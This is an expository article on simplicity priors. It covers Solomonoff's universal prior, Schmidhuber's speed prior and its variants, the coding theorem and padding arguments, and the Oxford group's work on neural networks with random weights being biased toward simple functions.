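# Simplicity priors and the universal prior as a guide to which programs a learner will find

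## How the universal prior and the speed prior weigh programs

A simplicity prior assigns a probability to every candidate explanation of some data before anyone sees the data, giving higher probabilities to explanations with shorter descriptions. In the best-known example, the universal prior, the explanations are computer programs, and each extra bit of length halves a program's probability. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Ray Solomonoff set out the basic ideas in a November 1960 report because he wanted to overcome serious problems in the use of Bayes's rule in statistics. About forty years later, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior, which penalises a program's runtime as well as its length.

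For every learning system, many programs fit the same training data but disagree about inputs outside it. The universal prior and the speed prior both bear on which of these programs the learner will find. Machine learning theorists have recently returned to Solomonoff's work, hoping to explain why large neural networks do well on inputs outside their training data. Sterkenburg (2026) describes this revival in *Solomonoff Induction* and is somewhat suspicious of it.

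### Many programs fit the same data

In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), Schmidhuber asks which number follows 2, 4, 6 and 8. Most people would answer 10. The formula n^5 − 5n^4 − 15n^3 + 125n^2 − 224n + 120 fits those four numbers equally well, for n = 1 to 4, but gives 250 for n = 5.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example small enough to count exactly how many functions fit the data. An unknown function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range. A learner sees that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to guess where it sends 0. The other sixteen inputs are unconstrained, so 19^16 functions fit, about 288 quintillion, and each of the nineteen possible answers for 0 comes from equally many of them. One of these functions returns its input unchanged, so it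 sends 0 to 0. Another returns the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19, and it sends 0 to 9.

A learner that settles on one of these functions must have some leaning that the data did not supply, called its inductive bias. This bias can be written as a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability before any data arrive. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the probability of each hypothesis after the data. It multiplies each prior probability by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the observed data, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. For a program that computes a definite answer, that second factor is 1 if the program fits the data and 0 if it does not. Data can therefore only remove such programs, and the relative odds of those that remain are still the ones set by the prior. This means that how the learner generalises depends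 entirely on the prior. Ebtekar and his co-authors show that if the prior treats all functions alike, every answer for input 0 still has a probability of 1/19 after the three observations. The same is true for every other input the learner has not observed.

A memorising solution fits the training data by storing each answer. In the example, it could be a table with three entries that returns 0 for any other input. A generalising solution fits the data with a rule that also holds for unseen inputs, such as "return the input" if the unknown function does that. If the table uses five bits for each number it stores, a fourth observation, such as 15 going to 15, rules out the three-entry table, and the four-entry table that replaces it is ten bits longer. The rule stays the same length. Under a prior that halves a program's share with every bit, each such observation therefore multiplies the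 odds in favour of the rule by 1,024. This advantage disappears when the answers follow no rule, as with a list of coin flips, because no program is much shorter than the table.

### Coin flips that spell out a program

A program's length in bits is defined only relative to the machine that runs it. A universal machine is a computer that can run any program, given as a string of bits. An interpreter for an ordinary programming language is a universal machine if it has unlimited memory. The universal machine chosen for measuring length is called the reference machine. The description length of an output x, also known as its Kolmogorov complexity K(x), is the length of the shortest program that produces x on that machine. A million repetitions of "01" have a short description because a small loop can print them, whereas the results of a million coin flips almost certainly have no description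 much shorter than the results themselves.

The construction requires the programs to be prefix-free, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. The strings 0, 10 and 11 are prefix-free, but 0 and 01 are not, because after a machine reads 0, the program could be over or could continue as 01. If |p| is the length of a program p in bits, then the sum of 2^-|p| over any prefix-free set is at most 1, which is called Kraft's inequality. For 0, 10 and 11, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1.

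Now let a fair coin supply the machine's input. A given program p turns up with probability 2^-|p|, since each of its |p| bits has to come out right. No program begins another, so the machine can never read two different programs in the same run, and the probabilities of all the programs that print x simply add up:

P(x) = Σ 2^-|p|, where the sum runs over every program p that outputs x.

The universal prior assigns a string the probability that a program written by fair coin flips will print it. *Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) motivates this prior with a string of one hundred 1s. If coin flips write the string directly, its probability is 2^-100, about 10^-30, the same as any other string of that length. Yet nobody who saw a hundred 1s in a row would attribute them to a fair coin, as Laplace observed around 1800. If the coin flips write a program instead, and a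 loop that prints a hundred 1s takes, for illustration, 30 bits on the reference machine, then the string has a probability of at least 2^-30, roughly one in a billion.

The same arithmetic gives the odds between any two programs. A 20-bit program has weight 2^-20 and a 30-bit program has weight 2^-30, so the shorter one is favored by 2^10, or 1,024 to 1. A 30-bit gap gives odds of more than a billion to one. However, no program has zero weight. Hutter and his co-authors trace the nonzero weights to Epicurus, who advised keeping every explanation that agrees with the observations, and the bias toward short programs to Occam, who preferred the simplest explanation.

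An output x collects weight from all its programs, including long ones that differ only in dead code, the parts of a program that one can change without changing what it computes. Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that the longer programs raise the total by no more than a constant factor. By his coding theorem, P(x) equals 2^-K(x) up to a factor that does not depend on x. *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity* (2025) uses the same result in base-2 logarithms, K(x) = −log P(x) ± O(1), where O(1) is an error that stays below a fixed limit for every x. P(x) is at least 2^-K(x) because the shortest program alone contributes that much. In the other direction, a fixed decoding program can give each output a codeword of about −log P(x) bits, and the decoder together with the codeword is itself a program for x. So if an output has a large total weight, some short program must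 print it, no matter how long the programs were that made up the total.

The choice of reference machine has a limited effect on description length. Any universal machine can run an interpreter for any other, so changing the machine adds at most the length of the interpreter, which is the same for all outputs. Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each stated this invariance theorem in the 1960s. This added length matters less as outputs grow longer, but for a single output the difference between two machines can be arbitrarily large, and critics of simplicity priors start from this point.

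### How many errors the universal prior allows

For prediction, theorists use a close relative of P, written M. M(x) is the probability that the machine's output starts with x, so M also covers sequences that never end. After a sequence x, the predicted probability of a 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x with a 1 attached. This amounts to applying Bayes' rule to all programs at once, which discards every program whose output contradicts x and weights each remaining program p by 2^-|p| when predicting the next bit. The coding theorem holds for M in a looser form, with an error that may grow with the logarithm of the length of x.

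*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) states that if a program of N bits generates the data, a predictor based on M makes fewer than N errors and then predicts the rest of the sequence perfectly. The bound comes from a halving argument. At the start, the programs consistent with the data have a combined weight of at most 1. When the predictor predicts the wrong bit, the programs that predicted the right bit held at most half of the remaining weight, and all the others are eliminated, so each error cuts the remaining weight at least in half. The weight can never fall below 2^-N, because the true program is never eliminated, so the predictor can make only about N errors.

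For a random source, such as a biased coin, the natural measure of error is the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities of the next bit. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected sum of these squared differences over an infinite sequence is at most K(μ)(ln 2)/2, where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the probabilities of the source μ. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the limit is about 347, so on average fewer than 35,000 predictions in the whole sequence are off by 0.1 or more.

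These guarantees all follow from the fixed share of the total weight that the universal prior gives every computable source. Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that came. Sterkenburg shows that the total loss of a mixture of this kind never exceeds that of any member by more than −log of the member's initial weight. A source μ with initial weight 2^-K(μ) has a shortest description of K(μ) bits, so not knowing the source in advance adds at most K(μ) bits of loss on any sequence. This bound is small for simple sources. For a source whose shortest description is a billion bits long, it permits hundreds of millions of errors, and a learner with limited data may never reach the point at which the guarantee helps.

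### Why nobody can compute the universal prior

Calculating P(x) exactly requires knowing which programs print x. Some programs run forever, and because of Turing's halting problem, no general procedure can always tell which ones. One can still run all programs for longer and longer and add the weight of each one that prints x. This total rises towards P(x), but nobody can know how much is still missing, since a program that has printed nothing for a trillion steps may yet print x.

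In 1963, Hilary Putnam found a different obstacle that applies to any predictor meant to succeed on every computable sequence, meaning every sequence that a computer can generate. In Sterkenburg's version, suppose that a computer could run a predictor whose forecasts eventually become accurate on all such sequences. The computer could then generate a sequence by running the predictor at each step and writing down a bit to which it gives a probability of one half or less. The predictor would never give the next bit of this sequence more than an even chance, so its forecasts would never become accurate, which contradicts the assumption. Any predictor that a computer can run, however much it resembles Solomonoff's, therefore does badly on some computable sequences.

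### The speed prior

Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objected that the universal prior also gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. A 40-bit program that needs a trillion years gets the same weight as one that finishes at once. Schmidhuber wanted a prior under which the outputs that no method can compute within time t have a combined probability at most inversely proportional to t. In *The New AI*, he wrote that the resulting measure is based on the fastest way of describing an object, whereas Solomonoff's is based on the shortest.

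He built it from FAST, a modified version of a search procedure that Levin had devised. In phase i, FAST runs every candidate program p of up to i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps, where |p| is the program's length in bits. In phase 3, for example, candidates of one bit get four steps each, those of two bits get two, and those of three bits get one. In phase 4 these allowances double, and candidates of four bits get their first step. The candidates of each length share the same total of 2^i steps in phase i. FAST produces each output as quickly as the fastest program for it would, up to a constant factor that grows with that program's length.

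A program p that needs t steps finishes in the first phase that allows it at least t steps, which is phase |p| + log t, rounded up. The Levin complexity Kt(x) is the smallest value of |p| + log t over all programs for x. Doubling the runtime adds as much to this sum as one extra bit of length, so taking a thousand times as long adds about ten bits. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) presents Levin's definition alongside another way of accounting for time, which is to fix a time limit in advance and find the shortest program that runs within it.

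This quantity predicts how long a search will take. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) proves, for a universal search of this family, that compressing a solution by Δ more bits makes the search find it 2^Δ times faster. If past experience lets a system write its solutions ten bits shorter, it finds them 1,024 times faster.

Schmidhuber turned the phases into a prior by giving phase i the probability 2^-i and, within each phase, giving every program that has printed x its usual 2^-|p|. A program that first finishes in phase |p| + log t gets a factor of 2^-(|p| + log t) from the phase and 2^-|p| from its length. It finishes again in all later phases, which only doubles its contribution. The weight of a program is therefore 2^(−2|p|)/t up to a constant factor, as Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) prove in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*.

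This formula penalizes program length twice, and Schmidhuber's coin-tossing version of the prior shows why. The procedure tosses a coin until heads comes up, and if that takes i tosses, it allows 2^i steps of computation. Each time the machine reads another bit of its program, a coin toss decides the bit and the allowance is cut in half. A long program is unlikely because the tosses must produce every one of its bits, and also because the initial allowance must be large enough to leave time to run after all the halvings, and large allowances are unlikely.

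Filan and his co-authors proposed a variant without the double count. They weigh each program by 2 to the power of minus its Levin cost, which is exactly 2^-|p|/t for a program p that runs for t steps. This variant meets Schmidhuber's demand about slow outputs. If no program can compute an output within T steps, every program for that output has a factor 1/t below 1/T. The factors 2^-|p| add up to at most 1 by Kraft's inequality, so all such outputs together have a weight below 1/T.

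| Prior | Weight of one program | One more bit of length | Twice the runtime | Time to compute for an output of n bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | 2^(−length) | halves the weight | no effect | not computable |
| Speed prior, Schmidhuber | 2^(−2 × length) ÷ runtime | quarters the weight | halves the weight | exponential in n |
| Speed prior, Filan and colleagues | 2^(−length) ÷ runtime | halves the weight | halves the weight | doubly exponential in n |

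The priors can rank the same two programs in opposite orders. Suppose one program has 20 bits and takes 2^25 steps (about 34 million), while another has 30 bits and produces the same output in 2^10 steps (1,024). The universal prior gives the shorter program 1,024 times the weight of the longer one. Under the 2016 variant by Filan and his co-authors, the Levin costs are 20 + 25 = 45 and 30 + 10 = 40, so the longer, faster program gets 2^5 = 32 times the weight of the shorter one. Schmidhuber's 2002 prior counts length twice, which makes the totals 40 + 25 = 65 and 60 + 10 = 70, so the shorter program gets 32 times the weight. In general, a program that is ten bits longer than another gets more weight under the 2016 variant if it runs more than 1,024 times as fast, and under the 2002 prior if it runs more than about a million times as fast.

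"The speed prior" can refer to different rankings of programs, depending on how runtime is penalised, so anyone who appeals to it needs to specify the penalty. The choice matters particularly for memorisation, because a strong enough penalty can shift weight from a generalising solution to a memorising one. A table of stored answers tends to be long, but looking up an entry can take very little time.

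The halving argument for the universal prior also limits the errors of a predictor that uses a speed prior, but the limit is higher because the true program has less weight. Suppose a program of 1,000 bits generates a sequence and needs n^2 steps for the first n bits. After a million bits, log t is about 40. Under the 2016 variant the true program still has a weight of 2^-1,040, so the predictor has made at most about 1,040 errors. This limit grows with the logarithm of n, whereas the universal prior had a fixed limit of 1,000, but that is a small drawback for a prior that a computer can at least in principle evaluate. Schmidhuber's version has a limit of about 2,040 on the same sequence, up to a constant.

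The two versions differ more sharply on random data. For any source whose probabilities a computer can estimate in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the data), Filan and colleagues bound how much more loss their predictor should expect than one that knows the source. After n predictions, the excess is at most 2D + 2√(LD), where L is the informed predictor's loss and D grows like log n. Their method gives no comparable bound for Schmidhuber's prior. A program that reproduces noisy data must include the noise in its own bits, and a prior that counts length twice penalises those bits twice, so the shortfall can grow in proportion to the amount of data. Filan and colleagues suspect that no such bound holds for Schmidhuber's prior, but they left the question open.

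The order is reversed for computing time, where Schmidhuber's prior is faster than the 2016 variant. After k phases of FAST, the part of Schmidhuber's prior that remains to be found is at most 2^-k. A good approximation for an output of n bits needs a little over 2n phases, which take exponential time. In the 2016 variant, long programs that finish quickly keep more of their weight, so the missing part shrinks only like 1/k and the number of phases has to grow exponentially. Neither prior is computable in polynomial time. If either were, Putnam's construction would generate, also in polynomial time, a sequence on which the predictor always errs, but the theorems allow only a logarithmic number of errors on such a sequence. On sequences that are easy to generate, computing Schmidhuber's prior takes polynomial time, while computing the variant takes exponential time.

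### From programs to network weights

A few researchers have applied these ideas to neural networks. Schmidhuber used a search almost identical to his coin-tossing procedure to look for the weights of small networks, and he reported that on several toy problems the resulting networks generalised to unseen data better than those trained by traditional methods. The approach did not spread, and *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025), which itself links network weights to prefix-free programs, concludes that none of the earlier theories in this line led directly to a practical training objective for large networks.

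Engineers train neural networks by gradient descent. A neural network is a fixed formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Gradient descent starts from random weights, measures how far the network's answers on the training data are from the correct ones, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this step many thousands of times. The basic procedure does not measure the length of a program or run candidates in phases, so any preference for simple solutions has to come from something else.

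One candidate for that route is the parameter-function map, which takes a network's weights to the function it computes. Many weight settings give the same function, much as many programs print the same output. If the weights are drawn at random, the network computes a function f with some probability P(f). This function prior is the counterpart of the universal prior, with random weights in place of coin flips. Researchers hold four main positions on whether P(f) favours short descriptions and whether gradient descent follows it.

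Some researchers think that random weights already favour simple functions and that trained networks mostly inherit this preference. Sterkenburg discusses experiments by Mingard and colleagues in which P(f) for a small network fell roughly as 2^-K(f), with K approximated by a standard compression algorithm. Others think the starting point and the steps of gradient descent determine the solution, regardless of how many weight settings implement it. A third group looks for a measure that suits networks better than program length does, such as circuit size, runtime or the weight norm (the overall size of the weights). *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) equates the weight norm with description length. Sceptics, including Sterkenburg, deny that any simplicity prior is universal. They hold that every learner a computer can run has its own restrictive bias, which suits some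 kinds of data and fails on others.

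## Why a simple program has more implementations

A short program can be made longer without changing what it computes, so every short program has many longer implementations. Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at Goodfire AI, asked in *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* whether the universal prior therefore counts simplicity twice. His example is a predictor that watches a video of a whirlpool. Suppose a 1,000-bit program makes one prediction and a rival prediction takes a 2,000-bit program. Adding arbitrary dead code to the first program gives nearly 2^1000 different 2,000-bit programs that all make the first prediction. That prediction therefore seems to have an advantage of nearly 2^1000 even before the length penalty is applied.

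Under the universal prior, the odds between the predictions are about 2^1000 to 1. They would be about 2^2000 to 1 if the two effects multiplied, as they do under some other priors. Schmidhuber's speed prior, for example, quarters a program's weight for every extra bit.

### Padding under the universal prior

Suppose we put m bits of dead code in front of a program p. There are 2^m ways to choose those bits, but each resulting program is m bits longer than p, so its weight is 2^-m times that of p. If these were the only factors, the padded programs for each m would together weigh as much as p, and the sum over m = 1, 2, 3 and so on would be infinite. This is impossible because, by Kraft's inequality, the weights of all programs add up to at most 1.

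The calculation so far leaves out the bits needed to mark where the dead code ends. The machine has to find the start of the real program using only the bits of the padded program. Suppose that an 8-bit keyword marks the start of dead code and is followed by m, the number of bits of dead code. The machine must also be able to tell where m ends. One way is to write a 1 for each binary digit of m after the first, then a 0, then those same digits. The number 1,000 has ten binary digits, so it takes nine 1s, a 0 and nine digits, or 19 bits. With the keyword, the marking takes 27 bits. All 2^1000 programs with 1,000 bits of dead code therefore add a total of only 2^-27 of p's weight, less than one part in a hundred million.

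Summing over every possible m does not change much. There are 2^k numbers with k + 1 binary digits, and each takes 2k + 1 bits to write, so together they contribute 2^-(k+1). These contributions, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, add up to 1. Only the keyword's length then reduces the total, and all the padding together adds 1/256 of p's weight. If dead code may also stand in front of other dead code, the figure rises to 1/255. A different way of marking the end would give a different fraction, but the number of bits this takes must always grow with m, since a fixed number would make the sum infinite again.

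One commenter in Bushnaq's thread did this calculation for the whirlpool example. With |G| bits marking the end of the dead code, 1,000 bits of padding raise the weight of the first prediction from 2^-1000 to 2^-1000 × (1 + 2^-|G|). Another commenter objected that any program can be padded. Putting the same dead code in front of the 2,000-bit program raises its weight by the same fraction, so the odds between the two programs do not change. Someone then asked whether the longer program has 2^1000 times fewer padded versions below a given maximum length. The commenter agreed but pointed out that the universal prior has no maximum length.

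### A uniform prior over programs of one length

When programs have a maximum length, the number of padded versions matters. Bushnaq suggested a prior that gives the same probability to every program of up to 10^90 bytes, which is more than any computer could store. The probability falls off exponentially only beyond that point. He expected this prior to behave almost exactly like the universal prior, even though it has no length penalty for any program short enough to use.

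To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the machine is given a string of 100 bits, and each of the 2^100 possible strings has the same probability, 2^-100. The machine reads from the left and stops when it has read a complete program. If the string begins with a 20-bit program, the machine never reads the other 80 bits, so 2^80 strings run this program. A 30-bit program leaves 70 bits unread, so 2^70 strings run it. The shorter program is therefore 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely to run, exactly the same ratio as under the universal prior. The unread bits are dead code, and they need no end marker because they run to the end of the string.

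The 20-bit program accounts for 2^80 of the 2^100 strings, a share of 2^-20, which is its weight under the universal prior. For any T of at least |p|, the share of strings that begin with p is 2^(T−|p|)/2^T, or 2^-|p|. In *The Coding Theorem* (2025), Leon Lang proves that the same result holds for infinite strings, because every infinite continuation of p makes the machine produce the same output. Lang credits Bushnaq and Matthias Dellago with independently rediscovering this "padding argument". The length penalty and the number of completions therefore describe the same quantity, and a prior that uses either one counts simplicity once.

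In practice the fixed-length prior differs from the universal prior only in leaving out programs longer than T bits. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, showed that it also keeps the universal prior's guarantee about errors. His learner sees a series of inputs and predicts a label of 0 or 1 for each. It starts from a uniform prior over all programs of T bits and updates by Bayes' rule. If the shortest program for the true source of the labels has C bits, and C is at most T, then the learner's total expected loss is at most C bits more than that of someone who knows the source. As with any mixture, this is because the implementations of the true source together hold at least 2^-C of the prior. If C is 1,000, the limit on this extra loss is 1,000 bits whether T is two thousand or a million. Bushnaq makes no assumption about how the inputs arise, so the bound still holds if later inputs look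 nothing like earlier ones.

He then made the scheme computable by stopping every program after t steps or when it exceeds a fixed amount of memory. The true source may need more time or memory than that, so the guarantee compares the learner only with programs that stay within the limits. The learner's expected loss is at most the expected loss of any such program plus that program's description length. Moving to another machine adds the length of an interpreter to the description length, multiplies the memory needed by a constant, and increases the running time from t to the order of t log t. This scheme gives a program the same weight whether it finishes at once or just within the limit, unlike the speed prior, which lowers a program's weight gradually as its runtime grows.

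Bushnaq thought the result mattered because people have argued extensively about whether a prior may penalize length, and the exponential decay turns out to be "almost baked into the setup". A commenter in the same thread argued more generally that the number of programs of up to n bits grows exponentially with n, so any probability measure over them has to fall at least exponentially with length, and the universal prior applies the mildest penalty possible. The commenter extended this to shortest programs, whose number also grows exponentially because every string has its own shortest program, which is at most a fixed amount longer than the string.

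This argument limits only the average over programs of a given length. The 2^n programs of n bits can have an average probability of at most 2^-n, but a prior could still put half its weight on one particular million-bit program. Counting completions is more specific because it determines each program's weight.

### Different programs for the same behaviour

Dead code is not the only reason that one behaviour has many implementations. Bubblesort, quicksort and mergesort all put a list in order, but they go through different steps, and none of them is a padded version of another. In *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* (2022), Nate Soares used this example to argue against measuring a function's simplicity by its shortest program. He proposed adding up the weights of all its programs and converting the total back into bits:

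alt-complexity of f = −log Σ 2^-|p|, where the logarithm has base 2 and the sum runs over every program p that computes f.

By this measure, two 17-bit programs have the same total weight as one 16-bit program, and 256 programs of equal length have the same total weight as one program eight bits shorter. The measure also matches how the universal prior makes predictions. Suppose the data have ruled out every program except one 4-bit program that predicts a 0 and three 5-bit programs that predict a 1. The 4-bit program has weight 2/32 and the three 5-bit programs have a total weight of 3/32, so the probability of a 1 is 3/5, even though the shortest program predicts a 0.

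Symmetries produce especially large families of programs. A program that draws a three-dimensional scene has to place the origin of its coordinates somewhere and point the axes in some direction. If these choices take 30 bits to write down, they make the program 30 bits longer. But every choice produces the same picture, so there are 2^30 such programs, and their total weight equals that of a single program 30 bits shorter. The same cancellation happens with dead code, but here the program uses the extra bits. Changing one of them changes every coordinate the program calculates without changing the picture.

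Soares thought that physics supports his measure. Describing a physical system requires choosing an origin, deciding which motion counts as rest and, in electromagnetism, fixing a "gauge", which roughly means choosing an angle at every point of space and time. None of these choices affects what anyone observes. He concluded that the laws of physics are much simpler by total weight than by shortest program, and that a good measure of simplicity should reflect this.

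Several commenters replied that the two measures differ by at most a constant, by the coding theorem, and Soares added a note accepting this. He still saw room for his argument. If the constant is 10 bits, a family of long programs can outweigh the best short program by up to 1,024 to 1, and our universe could be one where the ratio is 512 to 1. This claim is weaker than his original, because the evidence from physics can never exceed the constant, which depends on the choice of language. A reviewer of the post noted that specialists had long understood the difference between the weight of the shortest program and the total weight of all the programs.

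### When a large total implies a short program

By the coding theorem, the picture of the scene must also have a single program that is about 30 bits shorter, up to a constant. This is surprising at first, because a program that draws the scene has to use some coordinates, and it is hard to see how it could avoid the 30 bits that specify them.

Lang's proof shows how, using a procedure that runs all programs in parallel and, whenever one halts, adds its weight to a running total for the output it printed. Each time the total for an output x reaches a new power of two, say 2^-k, the procedure gives x a new codeword of k + 1 bits. The codewords of x have different lengths, and their weights add up to at most P(x), the total weight of all programs for x. By Kraft's inequality, every output can therefore get its codewords without any codeword being the beginning of another. To decode a codeword,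 one repeats the procedure until it assigns that codeword to some output, then prints the output. The resulting program for the scene consists of instructions for the procedure and a codeword for the picture, with no coordinates of its own. The instructions are the same for every output, and their length is the constant in the theorem. This constant need not be small. If the instructions take 300 bits, a family of long programs can outweigh the shortest program by a factor of roughly 2^300.

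The programs must also be "self-delimiting", meaning that each one marks its own end. Chaitin proved the equality for such programs in 1975. Lang notes that without this requirement, the two measures agree only up to an error that grows logarithmically.

The proof relies on recognising when two programs have the same output. For finite strings, one can wait until both programs halt and compare what they printed. For functions with infinitely many inputs, no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs always agree. In *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* (2025), Lang therefore concludes that the coding theorem probably fails for functions, and that the commenters who applied it to Soares's measure were probably wrong. A function could then have a large total weight because many long programs compute it, without necessarily having a short one. Lang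 also finds that the total weight of a hypothesis that assigns probabilities to sequences can change by more than a constant factor from one universal machine to another, whereas a prior built on shortest descriptions changes by at most a constant factor.

A weaker guarantee holds for one kind of infinite behaviour, programs that list the members of a set and may never finish. Robert Solovay proved that the shortest program for a set is at most about three times as long as −log of the probability that a random program lists it. Vereshchagin's *Kolmogorov complexity of enumerating finite sets* reduced the factor from three to two for finite sets. Shekhovtsov and Zakharov's *Enumerating Complexity Revisited* (2023) extended this to infinite sets, apart from logarithmic terms. If a random program lists a set with probability 2^-100, some program of roughly 200 bits lists it. For a finite string,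 the figure would be 100 bits plus a constant.

The problem does not arise for functions with finitely many inputs. The unknown function in the previous section's example takes a number from 0 to 18, so one can write it as a list of nineteen numbers. That list is a finite string, so the coding theorem applies to it in full.

The decoding procedure may also take far longer than any of the programs whose weights it adds up, because it runs every program. An output could therefore have many long, fast programs and a short program that is too slow to run in practice. According to *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022), it is unclear whether an output that a fast procedure generates with probability δ must have a Levin complexity (program length plus log runtime) of about log(1/δ).

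The answer is better known for programs that may use random bits. If a fast procedure generates a string of n bits with probability δ, then a randomised version of the string's Levin complexity is at most a constant multiple of log(1/δ), plus a term of order log n. This result needs no unproven assumptions. *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (2024) describes a related theorem by Lu, Oliveira and Zimand, which covers every distribution that a fast program can sample. Their measure of length does not count the random bits, and it requires a short program that prints the string within the time limit for most choices of those bits. So a version of the coding theorem holds under a time limit, but it guarantees something weaker than a short, fast program that uses no random bits.

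A time limit can also remove a simple program's whole family of implementations, since adding dead code to a slow program does not make it faster. *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (Antunes, Matos and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a book on number theory. A short program could derive all of the book's theorems from a few definitions, but only after a very long time, while a long program that contains the text could print it immediately. Without a time limit, almost all of the book's weight comes from short, slow programs. Under a tight limit, only the long programs that contain the text remain, and the book's weight falls to about that of a string with no pattern. The paper uses this to define the "depth" of a string as the time one must allow before the programs that have finished make up a given fraction of the string's total weight.

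### Languages in which dead code is expensive

A uniform prior over programs of one length favours short programs only to the extent that the unused part of the string is free to vary. On the machine in the earlier example, all the leftover bits are free because the machine stops reading. If the language instead has no way to stop early and requires a 1 before every bit the machine should skip, only half of the leftover bits are free. With T = 100, a 20-bit program then has 2^40 versions and a 30-bit program has 2^35, so the odds in favour of the shorter program are 32 to 1, down from 1,024 to 1. If the language requires zeros in all unused space, each program has exactly one version and the odds are even. The universal prior would still favour the shorter program by 1,024 to 1 in both cases, since it depends only on the length of the program itself.

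Some languages have no dead code. For example, every function from the whole numbers 0 to 18 to the same range can be written as a polynomial of degree at most 18, with whole-number coefficients from 0 to 18, if we take the remainder after division by 19. There are 19^19 choices of coefficients and 19^19 functions, so each function has exactly one set of coefficients. Even a rule that looks simple, such as "return the input", has only one implementation, with a coefficient of 1 for x and 0 for every other term. Changing any coefficient, including a zero, changes the function. A uniform prior over coefficients is therefore a uniform prior over functions, which leaves every answer for input 0 equally likely, as in the earlier example. Bushnaq also doubts that a uniform prior over polynomials behaves much like one over programs, and he expects the result for programs to carry over only to some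 kinds of neural network.

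## The view that random weights already favour simple functions

Ard Louis, Chris Mingard, Guillermo Valle-Pérez and their colleagues, a group centred on the University of Oxford, think that neural networks with random weights produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones. In this respect networks would behave more like programs than like the polynomials described above, where every function is equally likely. The group thinks this preference for simple functions, which a network has before any training, is the main reason that trained networks generalise.

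Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, estimated the function prior P(f) by sampling. They drew weights from a fixed distribution, such as a bell curve centred on zero, and recorded the network's output for every possible input. They repeated this many millions of times and counted how often each complete set of outputs occurred. The procedure uses no training data or gradient steps.

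As with programs, the functions that fit the training data keep the relative odds the prior gave them. If gradient descent reaches each of these functions about as often as random draws would, P(f) determines how the network generalises. Valle Pérez and colleagues informally assumed that gradient descent does this, and the group later tested the assumption on image data.

### An upper limit on the probability of complex functions

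The theoretical argument uses an inequality that Kamaludin Dingle, Camargo and Louis published in 2018 for many kinds of map:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK′(f) + b)

Here K′(f) is a computable stand-in for the description length of f, and a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on f. If a is 1, every extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have.

The reasoning is close to that of the coding theorem, with the map from weights to functions in place of the universal machine. If the map is easy to describe, every probable output has a short description.

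The inequality is useful only under certain conditions. Describing the map and the size of its input space must take far fewer bits than describing the output. Several inputs must lead to the same output, since otherwise the probabilities could not differ. The inputs must also come from a uniform distribution or another that is easy to describe. Valle Pérez and colleagues argued that neural networks meet these conditions because a short program can evaluate a network of a given shape with any weights, and many weight settings compute the same function. The inequality had already worked well for the map from an RNA sequence to its folded shape and for a model of option prices.

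However, the inequality does not force a map to be biased. If all 2^128 possible outputs were equally likely, each would have a probability of 2^-128, which is low enough to satisfy the inequality even for the most complex output. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledged this. According to the theory, a strongly biased map favours simple outputs, but only experiments or a separate proof can show that the bias exists.

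Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) added in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* that the only rigorous proof concerns the true description length, and only when it is large. In the group's main experiments, each function is a string of just 128 bits, probably shorter than any program that could run the network. The inequality fits those experiments well, but the theory does not yet fully explain why.

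### Networks with seven inputs

The group's test case is a network that takes seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 0 or 1. There are 2^7 = 128 possible combinations of inputs, so a string of 128 answers specifies a function, and there are 2^128 such functions, about 3 × 10^38. The 2018 network had two hidden layers of 40 units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Valle Pérez and colleagues checked that the network could express almost all of the 2^128 functions.

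They measured complexity with a method based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which splits a string into pieces that have not appeared earlier in it and counts them. A string of 128 zeros gets a very low value, and the results of 128 coin flips usually get a high one. They got similar results using the size of the smallest Boolean expression for each function, and using two measures of how easily a change in the input changes the output.

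In samples of up to 10^10 weight settings, every function with a high probability had a low complexity. The probabilities closely followed Zipf's law, under which the r-th most probable function has probability 1/(r ln N), where N is the number of functions. For N = 2^128, the most probable function comes up about once in 89 draws, compared with once in 3 × 10^38 if all functions were equally likely. Extrapolated to all N functions, the law implies that P(f) varies by 39 orders of magnitude, but 10^10 draws can reveal only about the first ten.

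Mingard and colleagues proved in a 2019 paper that a bias exists for one very simple network, the perceptron. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight and returns 1 if the sum is above zero. Suppose it has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and weights of size 3 and 1. It returns 1 for three of the four possible input combinations if both weights are positive, two if only the larger weight is positive, one if only the smaller is, and none if neither is. Whatever the sizes of the weights, each combination of signs gives a different count, and random weights make all the sign combinations equally likely. With seven inputs, the number of input combinations for which the perceptron returns 1 is therefore equally likely to be any number from 0 to 127.

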